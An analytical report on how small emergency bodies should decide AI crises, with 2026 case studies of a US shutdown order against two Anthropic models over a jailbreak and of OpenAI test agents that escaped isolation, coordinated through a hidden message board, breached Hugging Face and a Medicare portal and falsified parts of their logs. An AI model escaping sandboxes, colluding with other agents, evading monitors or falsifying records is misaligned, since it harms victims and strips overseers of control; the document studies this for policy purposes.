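# Small emergency decision bodies for AI crises: what historical precedents teach

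## What an emergency decision body is and what an AI emergency asks of it

An emergency decision body is a small group that meets in a crisis to decide, or to advise the one person who decides, within hours or days. Governments have long convened such groups for wars, epidemics and terrorist attacks. An AI emergency is an event involving an advanced AI system that threatens serious harm and calls for decisions within days. The same kind of group would then face less familiar choices, such as whether to shut a system down, whether to warn another government and what to tell the public. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Preparation elsewhere is mostly limited to reporting requirements. California, New York and the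 European Union require AI incident reports, but according to The Future Society's *AI security policy*, no US federal plan governs what happens once a system crosses a dangerous capability threshold.

### Decider, adviser and operator

People easily confuse three roles in such a crisis. The decider is the person or group with legal authority to give the order. Advisers tell the decider what seems to be happening and what the options are. The operator has access to the machines and carries the order out.

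The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in July 2026, gives the jobs of deciding on a shutdown, advising on it and carrying it out to different parties. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the Department of Homeland Security could issue a shutdown order (a legally binding order to restrict, suspend or switch off an AI system) after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. The developer, meaning the company that trains and runs the model, would have to obey. Penalties for defying an emergency order would reach $20 million a day, so the sponsors evidently considered that a developer might refuse.

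A body may hold only one of these roles. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a US research organisation, in which players sat as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council. That committee recommends and the President decides, so even a unanimous recommendation is not an order. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticises lawmakers' proposals for leaving unclear who can trigger a shutdown, what would be shut off and when that would be justified. Naming a department only partly settles these questions, since a specific person has to sign the order, even at three in the morning. Pre-delegation helps by authorising a subordinate in advance to act if nobody can reach the decider.

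The body could sit in a government, in an international organisation or inside a developer. A government has legal powers and intelligence services but usually does not control the machines. An international organisation can reach many countries at once, but it can rarely order a company to do anything. It can still prepare for a crisis. Chatham House, the London policy institute, points to protocols that organisations can activate without waiting for states to agree, and suggests extending the Financial Stability Board's crisis arrangements to AI-driven financial shocks. A developer sees the problem first and controls the system, but the people who decide, advise and operate may all work for the same company. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear thresholds in the industry's safety frameworks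 for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, so it urges developers to write and rehearse escalation protocols.

### Five design rules

Wherever the body sits, its designers must decide who belongs to it, how it secures dissent, what it records, when its authority ends and who reviews it afterwards. Each rule guards against a way small groups go wrong, but also reduces speed, secrecy or candour to some degree.

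An emergency decision body cannot judge a technical report without technical experts. If all its experts come from the developer, it risks capture, meaning that experts or officials serve the interests of those they advise on or oversee. Independent members help supply expertise and reduce the risk of capture, but every added member lengthens the discussion and might leak information.

Mandated dissent is a rule that someone must argue against the favoured option before the group decides. It is meant for meetings where everyone is tired, the chair has already spoken and the group agrees too early. It takes time, and it can become a formality if members know the critic is arguing only because the rule requires it.

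A record of deliberations stops members from changing their account of their part later, and any serious inquiry will need one. But members who expect their words to appear in a newspaper may withhold tentative doubts that the group needs to hear. The usual compromise is a sealed record, which covers the deliberations in full, stays closed for a fixed period and then opens. California has a related measure. The statute text on CounselStack exempts reports of critical safety incidents from the state's public records law. An exemption alone, with no date for opening the file, protects secrets but does not guarantee an eventual public account.

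The time limit exists because emergency powers can outlast emergencies. A sunset clause usually sets the limit by ending a power on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Seeking renewal takes members away from the crisis to argue for their own authority, and the date may fall at a bad moment.

Ex post review is an inquiry after the emergency into what the body decided, on what grounds and with what result. In November 2026, the California governor's administration published proposals that would require a review after each shutdown order. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the state's Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate, identify lessons and update its guidance. Members who expect an inquiry have a reason to take care, but also a reason to choose whatever will be easiest to defend, which could mean shutting down too much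 or waiting for one more test.

### When the body should meet

The most discussed AI emergency is loss of control, a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) takes this definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and builds a response framework on it. Other definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* requires only that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Somani and colleagues include any situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

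The choice of definition affects when the body meets. It may not be clear whether regaining control is "extremely costly" until somebody has tried, so a body that waited for the narrow definition to be met would probably convene after the easier options were gone. A body using the broader definition would convene sooner, but it would also meet unnecessarily more often.

A trigger, a condition set in advance that convenes the body or unlocks a power, must therefore be based on something people can observe. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. Level 1 covers signs that appear only in research settings or controlled evaluations. Level 2 begins with isolated incidents in production, or with several research findings that converge on the same indicator. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir,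 van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises without triggers, in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing criminals who were exploiting a fictional AI model for cyberattacks. The officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

An AI emergency need not involve loss of control. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) also covers a foreign actor stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and users getting round a model's safeguards to develop biological weapons. Some loss of control is also too slow to be an emergency. The House of Lords Library describes a passive form in which people gradually stop overseeing AI systems because of misplaced trust or competitive pressure, a problem no committee could resolve within days.

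Experts disagree about how near the severe cases are. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control. That was before the June order against two of Anthropic's Claude models and before an agent built on OpenAI models breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. The Singapore Consensus, from August, still treats recent experiments as evidence about component capabilities rather than about full loss of control.

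### What the body has to do

An emergency decision body's first job is to verify an ambiguous report. Players in the RAND exercises learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who had launched it. They wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves in the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but to get China's rapid help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI agent. They could hardly do both, so they looked for steps that made sense whatever the cause, such as hardening critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Analysts from RAND and other organisations filled 33 of the 50 seats across four two-hour sessions, so the exercises are decent evidence of which questions an informed group will raise, but much weaker evidence of how exhausted officials would answer them on the fourth day of a crisis.

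The next task is containment, some of which can be automatic. For accidents, such as many AI agents interacting faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are automatic cut-offs like those that halt stock trading in a crash. A system that works against its operators calls instead for escalating steps, from isolating a single system to cutting networks to shutting down power. Someone must authorise each step separately, and this is the emergency decision body's role.

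An emergency body also has to deal with foreign governments and the public. Players in all four RAND exercises thought cooperation with China was vital against a rogue agent and wanted a back channel in place beforehand. The European officials found international negotiation too slow during the crisis, and debated whether to share threat intelligence only with trusted partners or more widely. The RAND groups that considered whether civilians should destroy machines that might pose a risk were split. More usefully, Shamir and colleagues report that specific, practical information for the most exposed actors helped more than broad warnings or silence.

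Gruetzemacher argues that containment can fail when service is restored, because lifting the restrictions before anyone has neutralised the threat recreates the conditions that made them necessary. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies behind and restart from them. He therefore wants each step of the restoration to wait until verification is complete, which conflicts with a sunset clause that expires on a fixed date. A renewable limit eases the conflict, provided that whoever renews it can see fresh evidence.

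### What differs from older crises

Companies own reactors and banks as well as AI models, but nuclear regulators keep resident inspectors on site. AI developers had no equivalent when Wasil and colleagues recommended that the US government introduce one. Most of the people who understand the most advanced models work for the companies that own them. The RAND players noticed this, and also that the government would depend on network owners for information about the system's behaviour. In the European exercises, officials had no trustworthy way to test the model themselves and relied on the developer's own risk assessments. The state had also funded that developer, so acting against it meant admitting that the state itself had failed, and capture could start there without any corruption.

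A shutdown order may also fail to reach every copy of a model, because it binds only those within one jurisdiction and copies may be running in several. In the European scenario, officials lost their leverage over the first developer when an equally capable model appeared with open weights, which anyone can download and run.

In an AI emergency, the AI system itself may interfere with the information the decision body receives. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes laboratory tests in which models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and made false statements about it when confronted. Human enemies also deceive, but they seldom operate inside the systems used to monitor them. The report stresses that such behaviour is rudimentary, and that models showing it typically fail in basic ways or get caught. Still, relying on the affected network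 for evidence and phone calls is a problem, which players in one RAND exercise raised. They wanted an out-of-band channel, a means of communication that does not depend on the affected systems.

### The time budget

All these tasks draw on one clock. The time from the start of an event until an order takes effect is a sum:

total = detect + verify + convene + decide + transmit + carry out

Suppose that a developer's AI agent starts copying itself onto rented servers in two countries. Every number in this example is invented.

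| Step | Group assembled on the day (invented hours) | Standing body (invented hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | 9 | 9 |
| Verify | 12 | 12 |
| Convene | 10 | 1 |
| Decide | 6 | 3 |
| Transmit | 4 | 1 |
| Carry out | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 54 | 39 |

A standing body has a duty roster, so it can convene faster. Agreed triggers and drafted options shorten the time needed to decide, and tested contacts shorten the time needed to transmit the decision. If a trigger convenes the members on suspicion, they can assemble while verification is still running, so convening adds almost no delay. Saving fifteen hours matters because, if the copies double every six hours, one copy becomes about 90 after 39 hours and 512 after 54.

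The body has little control over the other 34 hours. Verification gets faster only if the government has technical staff with access to the model, and carrying out the decision depends on the developer, cloud companies and foreign authorities. For a government body, detection includes waiting for the developer's report. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow the developer 15 days (360 hours) to report. The California proposals would cut the state's 15-day deadline to 48 hours, or 24 where catastrophe is imminent, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic-language account of the same document. Even a full 24-hour wait would be longer than any single term in the table.

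Now suppose the copies become unrecoverable after 24 hours. Both groups would act too late, since even cutting the three middle terms to zero would leave 34 hours. Only acting on an unverified report would be fast enough, at 9 + 13 = 22 hours. Even that works only if no meeting is needed, because a circuit breaker trips or a subordinate holds pre-delegated authority. Gruetzemacher accepts that some events could happen too fast for humans to decide on a response, but he considers automatic cut-offs generally unsuitable for widespread shutdowns of power or production, where a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

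## The June 2026 order against two Claude models

In June 2026, US officials took about a day to force two advanced AI models offline and 18 days to lift the order. Anthropic, a San Francisco developer, made the models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Officials feared that attackers could misuse Fable 5, but neither model had escaped human control. The officials had to judge a technical finding that Anthropic considered minor.

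Much of what the public knows about the decision comes from unnamed sources, both officials and people close to the companies, many of whom had a side to defend. The firmer evidence is the Commerce Department's letters, Anthropic's statements and a Commerce official's later testimony to Congress.

### The policy in force on 9 June

President Trump had signed an executive order on advanced AI models on 2 June. Developers could volunteer a model for up to 30 days of classified government testing before release, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to set up the tests, while the Commerce Department had only a consulting role. Trump had rejected an earlier draft with a 90-day window because he feared it would stifle innovation. The final text barred mandatory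 licensing, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). It also gave the government no way to stop a release, according to the Financial Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). Agencies had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework, according to Latham & Watkins (2026).

No formal process existed when Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards meant to block that ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted organisations for defensive work. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to the company who said that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved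 its release. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source on the company's side who claimed only that officials had not objected.

Anthropic and the government were already on bad terms before the order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling it a supply chain risk. They had also quarrelled over who could use Mythos. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Anthropic added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the same report, the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The White House says it first threatened Anthropic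 with such controls a couple of weeks before the order, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Officials therefore had a remedy in mind before they heard of the problem that triggered the order. This saves time, but it can also lead officials to treat new evidence as confirmation that the remedy is needed.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Herrera and Nolan attribute this to two unnamed sources familiar with Amazon. Jassy apparently told Bessent that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of every leading developer's models. At least five other companies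 contacted officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' unnamed sources.

National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross then called a meeting of top White House officials, according to The Decoder's summary of Axios' reporting. The White House also asked the NSA to help review the problem. According to unnamed sources in WIRED's *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), the NSA replied that it believed users could remove Fable 5's safeguards, and this prompted the restrictions.

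The administration and Anthropic agree that they spoke on Friday 12 June before the order arrived, but on little else about that day. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1 pm Eastern Time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. The two sides also dispute whether officials could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, an official says the company claimed he was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denies there was a retreat and says executives were in touch within 15 minutes. David Sacks, a White House adviser who had repeatedly clashed with Anthropic (Fortune,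 2026), wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei at Trump's direction, according to an unnamed US official in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. Amodei called back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Users lost access by about 10 pm.

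Carrying out the order took less than five hours, because Anthropic controlled the service and complied. How long officials spent on verification is less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. He named the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as the office that assesses models. S&P Global (2026), which reported the hearing, gives no date or finding for such an assessment, and WIRED's sources credit the NSA instead. Unless officials relied on tests run before the release, they had about a day to check what Jassy had told them.

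### Two accounts of the danger

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy. Bloomberg (2026) reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Unnamed officials gave a fuller explanation. They thought that anyone who got past Fable 5's safeguards could use the hacking abilities of Mythos. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) added, from a single source, a suspicion that a China-linked group had already gained access to Mythos. Anthropic's response also played a part, according to someone familiar with the government's thinking, who told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

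Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, called the finding narrow. The company said the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, reported, as the first statement had not, that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. By then Anthropic had tried the same task on eight other models, including the less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all of them completed it.

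Anthropic also said a bypass might be harmless, because it had set Fable 5's filters to block many requests that were probably innocent. A user could get such requests past the filters without reaching anything dangerous, and Anthropic put Amazon's finding in this category. But it conceded that no developer could make safeguards perfect, and that someone would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

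The two sides were partly answering different questions. Anthropic's comparison concerns what Amazon's researchers got out of the model, which does seem to have been little, while officials worried about what someone else might get out of it next. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. A single bypass is some evidence that others exist, but Anthropic had already said at launch that they did, and every developer's safeguards have them.

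Anthropic ran the comparison tests itself. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read the Amazon report and thought the government's response was "way out of line" with it, though Anthropic had shown her the report. The case for treating this as an emergency therefore depends heavily on what the NSA found. The public evidence does not show whether the agency had a general method of removing the safeguards, which would make the alarm reasonable, or had only reproduced Amazon's result, which would make a worldwide shutdown look out of proportion.

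### Why export law, and why everyone lost access

The government had no dedicated power to switch off a model, though members of Congress have since introduced bills to create one. Export law let it act quickly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Kessler told Congress that such a letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Lutnick relied on a 2018 statute that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the statutory power before.

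The regulation did not fit the order well. Anthropic's customers send prompts to a remote service and get answers back, but they never receive the model itself. Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bill pending in Congress would give the department the power over remote access that it assumed it already had. The regulation also concerned particular countries, whereas the order applied to foreigners from anywhere. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still considered the legal authority plausible. The government could argue, for example, that access gives away some of the technology because rivals can train their own models on a large enough collection of Claude's answers. According to the Harvard essay, this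 argument would probably fail, because the same rules do not treat the mere possibility of access to a technology as a release of it.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models but covered Anthropic's own foreign staff as well as its foreign customers. Under export law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Even checking every login would not have been enough. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) notes that many companies build such models into their own tools, which may pass along prompts from employees of any nationality. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone and left its other models running.

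If the US official described the phone call accurately, Lutnick wanted a complete shutdown. The order he signed restricted only foreigners, but nobody could comply with it without shutting the models down for everyone. Such indirect orders make it hard to hold the decision-maker accountable, because the signed text does not state what he chose to do. The shutdown also took a defensive tool away from allied countries, although the stated worry was about China and Russia.

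### Restoration and the limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. The next day, company representatives met CAISI researchers and people from Cairncross's office at the Commerce Department, with Lutnick on the phone from the G7 summit in France, according to one of WIRED's sources. The talks ended with the controls still in place. Anthropic wanted to prove that it had already resolved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate, according to Axios' unnamed official. The company trained a new classifier, a small automated filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks harmless requests from programmers doing routine work more often.

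On 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5 but returned first, to government-approved users. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July.

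This staged return resembles the stepwise restoration that Gruetzemacher recommends. But the new filter dealt with one technique, while officials had reportedly feared that users could remove the safeguards entirely. Either further testing eased that fear or the fear had been too broad from the start. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account of CAISI's view is accurate, the fear was more likely too broad from the start.

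Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, quick notice of significant jailbreaks and computing power for tests. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use and how easily others could obtain it. This would be an improvement, because officials had no agreed trigger for action in June, but companies that sell AI models would be writing the scale.

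On 26 June, before Fable 5 was back, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, announced a restriction on its own new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. At the administration's request, the model would temporarily go only to a select group of government-approved customers (Newsday, 2026). The voluntary framework from the 2 June order was still unfinished. OpenAI described the restriction as a short-term step towards a wider release, but it also said that the government reviews were not sustainable, according to Axios. OpenAI might have agreed to the request anyway, but after 12 June a developer could hardly assume that it was free to refuse. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary path.

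### The order and the five design rules

The known participants on 11 and 12 June were Trump, Lutnick, Bessent, Cairncross and other White House officials, with the NSA as technical adviser. None of the main accounts describes a National Security Council meeting or places an independent expert among the advisers before the letter went out. Kessler testified that the order did not go through an interagency review. The group grew quickly afterwards, and most of the expertise arrived once the models were off. The White House science office and the Treasury's chief information officer joined the technical discussions, and one source told Axios that Washington held scores of meetings with far more agencies than a single technical issue would seem to need.

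As far as the accounts show, nobody had the job of arguing against the order. Anthropic objected, but officials could easily discount objections from the company they were about to restrict, especially one they already distrusted. A dissenter inside the group could have asked whether other public models would do the same thing as Fable 5. Anthropic says it had checked this by Friday evening, so there was time to answer the question. Jassy's reported concern about all leading models would have been another reason to ask why the order named only one developer. Outside experts made some of these arguments in an open letter with more than 80 signatories, but they sent it on Sunday, two days late.

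The order left little public record. "Is informed" letters are confidential, and the public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June. Anthropic says the government had given it only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. It is not known whether anyone took minutes at the White House. Before Congress, Kessler would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns. A sealed record, opened some years from now, could at least show what the NSA concluded and whether officials gave Anthropic a fair chance to respond.

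The order had no end date either. Lutnick imposed the licence requirement "until further notice", and in his second letter he reserved the right to change its scope and the list of approved organisations at any time. The order lasted eighteen days, which is short for an emergency measure, but no rule limited its length. A fixed end date would have required Lutnick to renew the order to keep it in force and, ideally, to say what the tests had shown by then.

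The closest thing to a review after the fact was Kessler's appearance in Congress, at a hearing formally about his bureau's budget. Representative Pramila Jayapal criticised ad hoc enforcement, and Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to making policy through private letters to individual companies. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order vacated, as The Next Web (2026) reported. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so the suit produced no ruling on whether Commerce had the power it used.

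In August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled in Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon that the department had acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism, Fortune (2026) reported. Her ruling concerned the supply chain label and does not establish why Lutnick acted in June. Sacks had denied that the two disputes were connected, and no independent review has tested his denial.

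## OpenAI's response to the July 2026 Hugging Face breach

AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and, from 11 to 13 July 2026, broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had to decide whether to stop its own models, five weeks after US officials forced two Anthropic models offline. No government ordered OpenAI to act. Its own staff had to notice the problem, advise on it, make the decision and carry it out.

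Almost everything public about those decisions comes from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* of 26 August. The company had legal reasons to word the report carefully, since 15 state attorneys general had already told it to preserve everything connected with the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). On the same day, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risks, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which examined what the agents did but not the company's decisions.

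### Two alerts before the attack

On Saturday 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual traffic in its research network. Responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were using a shared software store to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. OpenAI's account of that day does not identify whom they advised or mention any senior manager.

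The store broke down a week later, and on 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline and rebuilt it. By OpenAI's own account, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or its significance, although responders had found it eight days earlier. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

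These decisions were harder than they look in hindsight. OpenAI often ran several tests at once, and employees struggled to keep up with the data, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*. Both incidents could pass for ordinary security faults, which engineers repair before carrying on. A better committee would not have helped, because nobody was required to convene it. OpenAI needed a trigger that obliged on-call staff to escalate, such as a rule that any contact between supposedly isolated agents must be reported to a named executive the same day. It is now drafting a list of such triggers, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

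### From the alert to the last shutdown

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and had reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. The alert that eventually led OpenAI to discover its role came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, just after five in the morning in San Francisco. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, still unaware of any link to Hugging Face. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, contacted the company and learned that its investigators had been investigating the same activity. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July, and within days members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act.

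| Step | Time taken | What OpenAI's account shows |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | About 199 hours | First confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data on 11 July at 04:38, alert on 19 July at 12:03 |
| Verify, convene and decide | 5 hours 34 minutes in total | Alert to first stopped tests; no separate times |
| Transmit | Not stated | Responders stopped the tests themselves |
| Carry out | About 1 to 10 days | New tests blocked by 20 July, related models reported shut down by 23 July, one more version found and shut down on 29 July |

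Detection took up 97% of the time before the first tests stopped, so a faster meeting could have saved a few hours at most. Those hours mattered to OpenAI because the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's monitoring tool, while responders were investigating. These hours mattered much less to Hugging Face, because the attack on it had ended six days earlier.

The last row is more worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on a shutdown order. OpenAI owned the models and the machines and wanted the models shut down, yet it took ten days to find the last running version. A government would have depended on OpenAI's staff to do the same search, and would have struggled to tell when it was complete.

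### Who could order a halt

Responders evidently had the authority to stop a test, since they did so on 19 July. It is less clear who could shut down a whole family of models. OpenAI says teams reported regularly to executive leadership once they understood the scope of the incident. It does not say when its chief executive, Sam Altman, or any board member first heard of it, or who ordered the wider shutdown. In its plan of action, the company promises to clarify "decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems, notifying affected parties and approving restoration. If these still needed clarifying in late August, staff probably improvised in July.

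OpenAI has since given responders something close to pre-delegated authority. It aims for its monitoring system to send an alert within 30 minutes of flagging a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects the safety, security and research teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June, by contrast, somebody had to make the case for stopping. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers. False alarms will also interrupt research. The rule relies on records of what the agents did, and the July agents had learned to falsify small parts of theirs.

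Two standing bodies sit above the responders. The Safety Advisory Group consists of internal safety leaders who assess models and safeguards and advise management. The Safety and Security Committee oversees the company's safety practices and belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or someone he designated made the final decision, and the board could reverse it. The advisory group therefore could not overrule management, and the board could do so only if someone told it in time.

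OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general requires an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release. But the model behind most of the July attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a committee focused on releases might have had no reason to review it. OpenAI says its safety governance process has reviewed the repairs made since the attack. It does not describe either body meeting during the crisis.

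Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026, left the final judgment on dangerous capabilities and safeguards to two people, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer. If they decided to proceed, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with power to elect board members, but did not need their consent. The officer's duties included approving training and deployment decisions, so a named second person at Anthropic could refuse, while OpenAI's advisers could only recommend. Anthropic also committed to rehearsing for emergencies such as a pause in training, a theft of model weights or a severe jailbreak. Both companies' rules mostly covered capability thresholds and releases, and would have given limited guidance to someone on call when a test went wrong.

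A threshold did help OpenAI in August. On 7 August the company concluded that Astra, its next model, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities, and it paused any Astra work that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning (a stage of training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it meant to deploy. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' questions about when the two-week pause began.

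OpenAI paused training again in September as more incidents came to light, and said it would restart once it had additional safeguards, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches 'extensive' review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. Such a condition makes more sense than a fixed date when nobody knows how long repairs will take, but it had a weakness, because OpenAI alone judged whether it had been met.

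### The Medicare portal and late notification

The review that followed the Hugging Face breach also uncovered an earlier one. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, by emailing an address for public reports of security flaws.

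The email went unread for almost 36 hours. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents that a minister released in November, another week passed before the news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator. Detection had taken about eight weeks, and OpenAI had then held the information for four more. An agreed contact in each government would have shortened only the delay after the email arrived.

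Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned to notify people even with partial information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI confirmed its role within about a day of making contact, because Hugging Face held half of the evidence. Early notification can therefore speed up verification as well as warn the victim.

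OpenAI may have been quicker in July mainly because Hugging Face had already announced an attack. In the Australian case, nobody was looking for a breach, and Kwon agreed that it might never have come to light without the email. A developer is under the least outside pressure to report a breach when nobody else has noticed it, which is also when the victim most needs to be told.

The news also did not reach the top of the company. Altman met Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, in early September and did not mention the breach. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules* that Kwon told the inquiry Altman had not known about it, although others at OpenAI had. The leaders of incident response had missed the message board in a similar way two months earlier.

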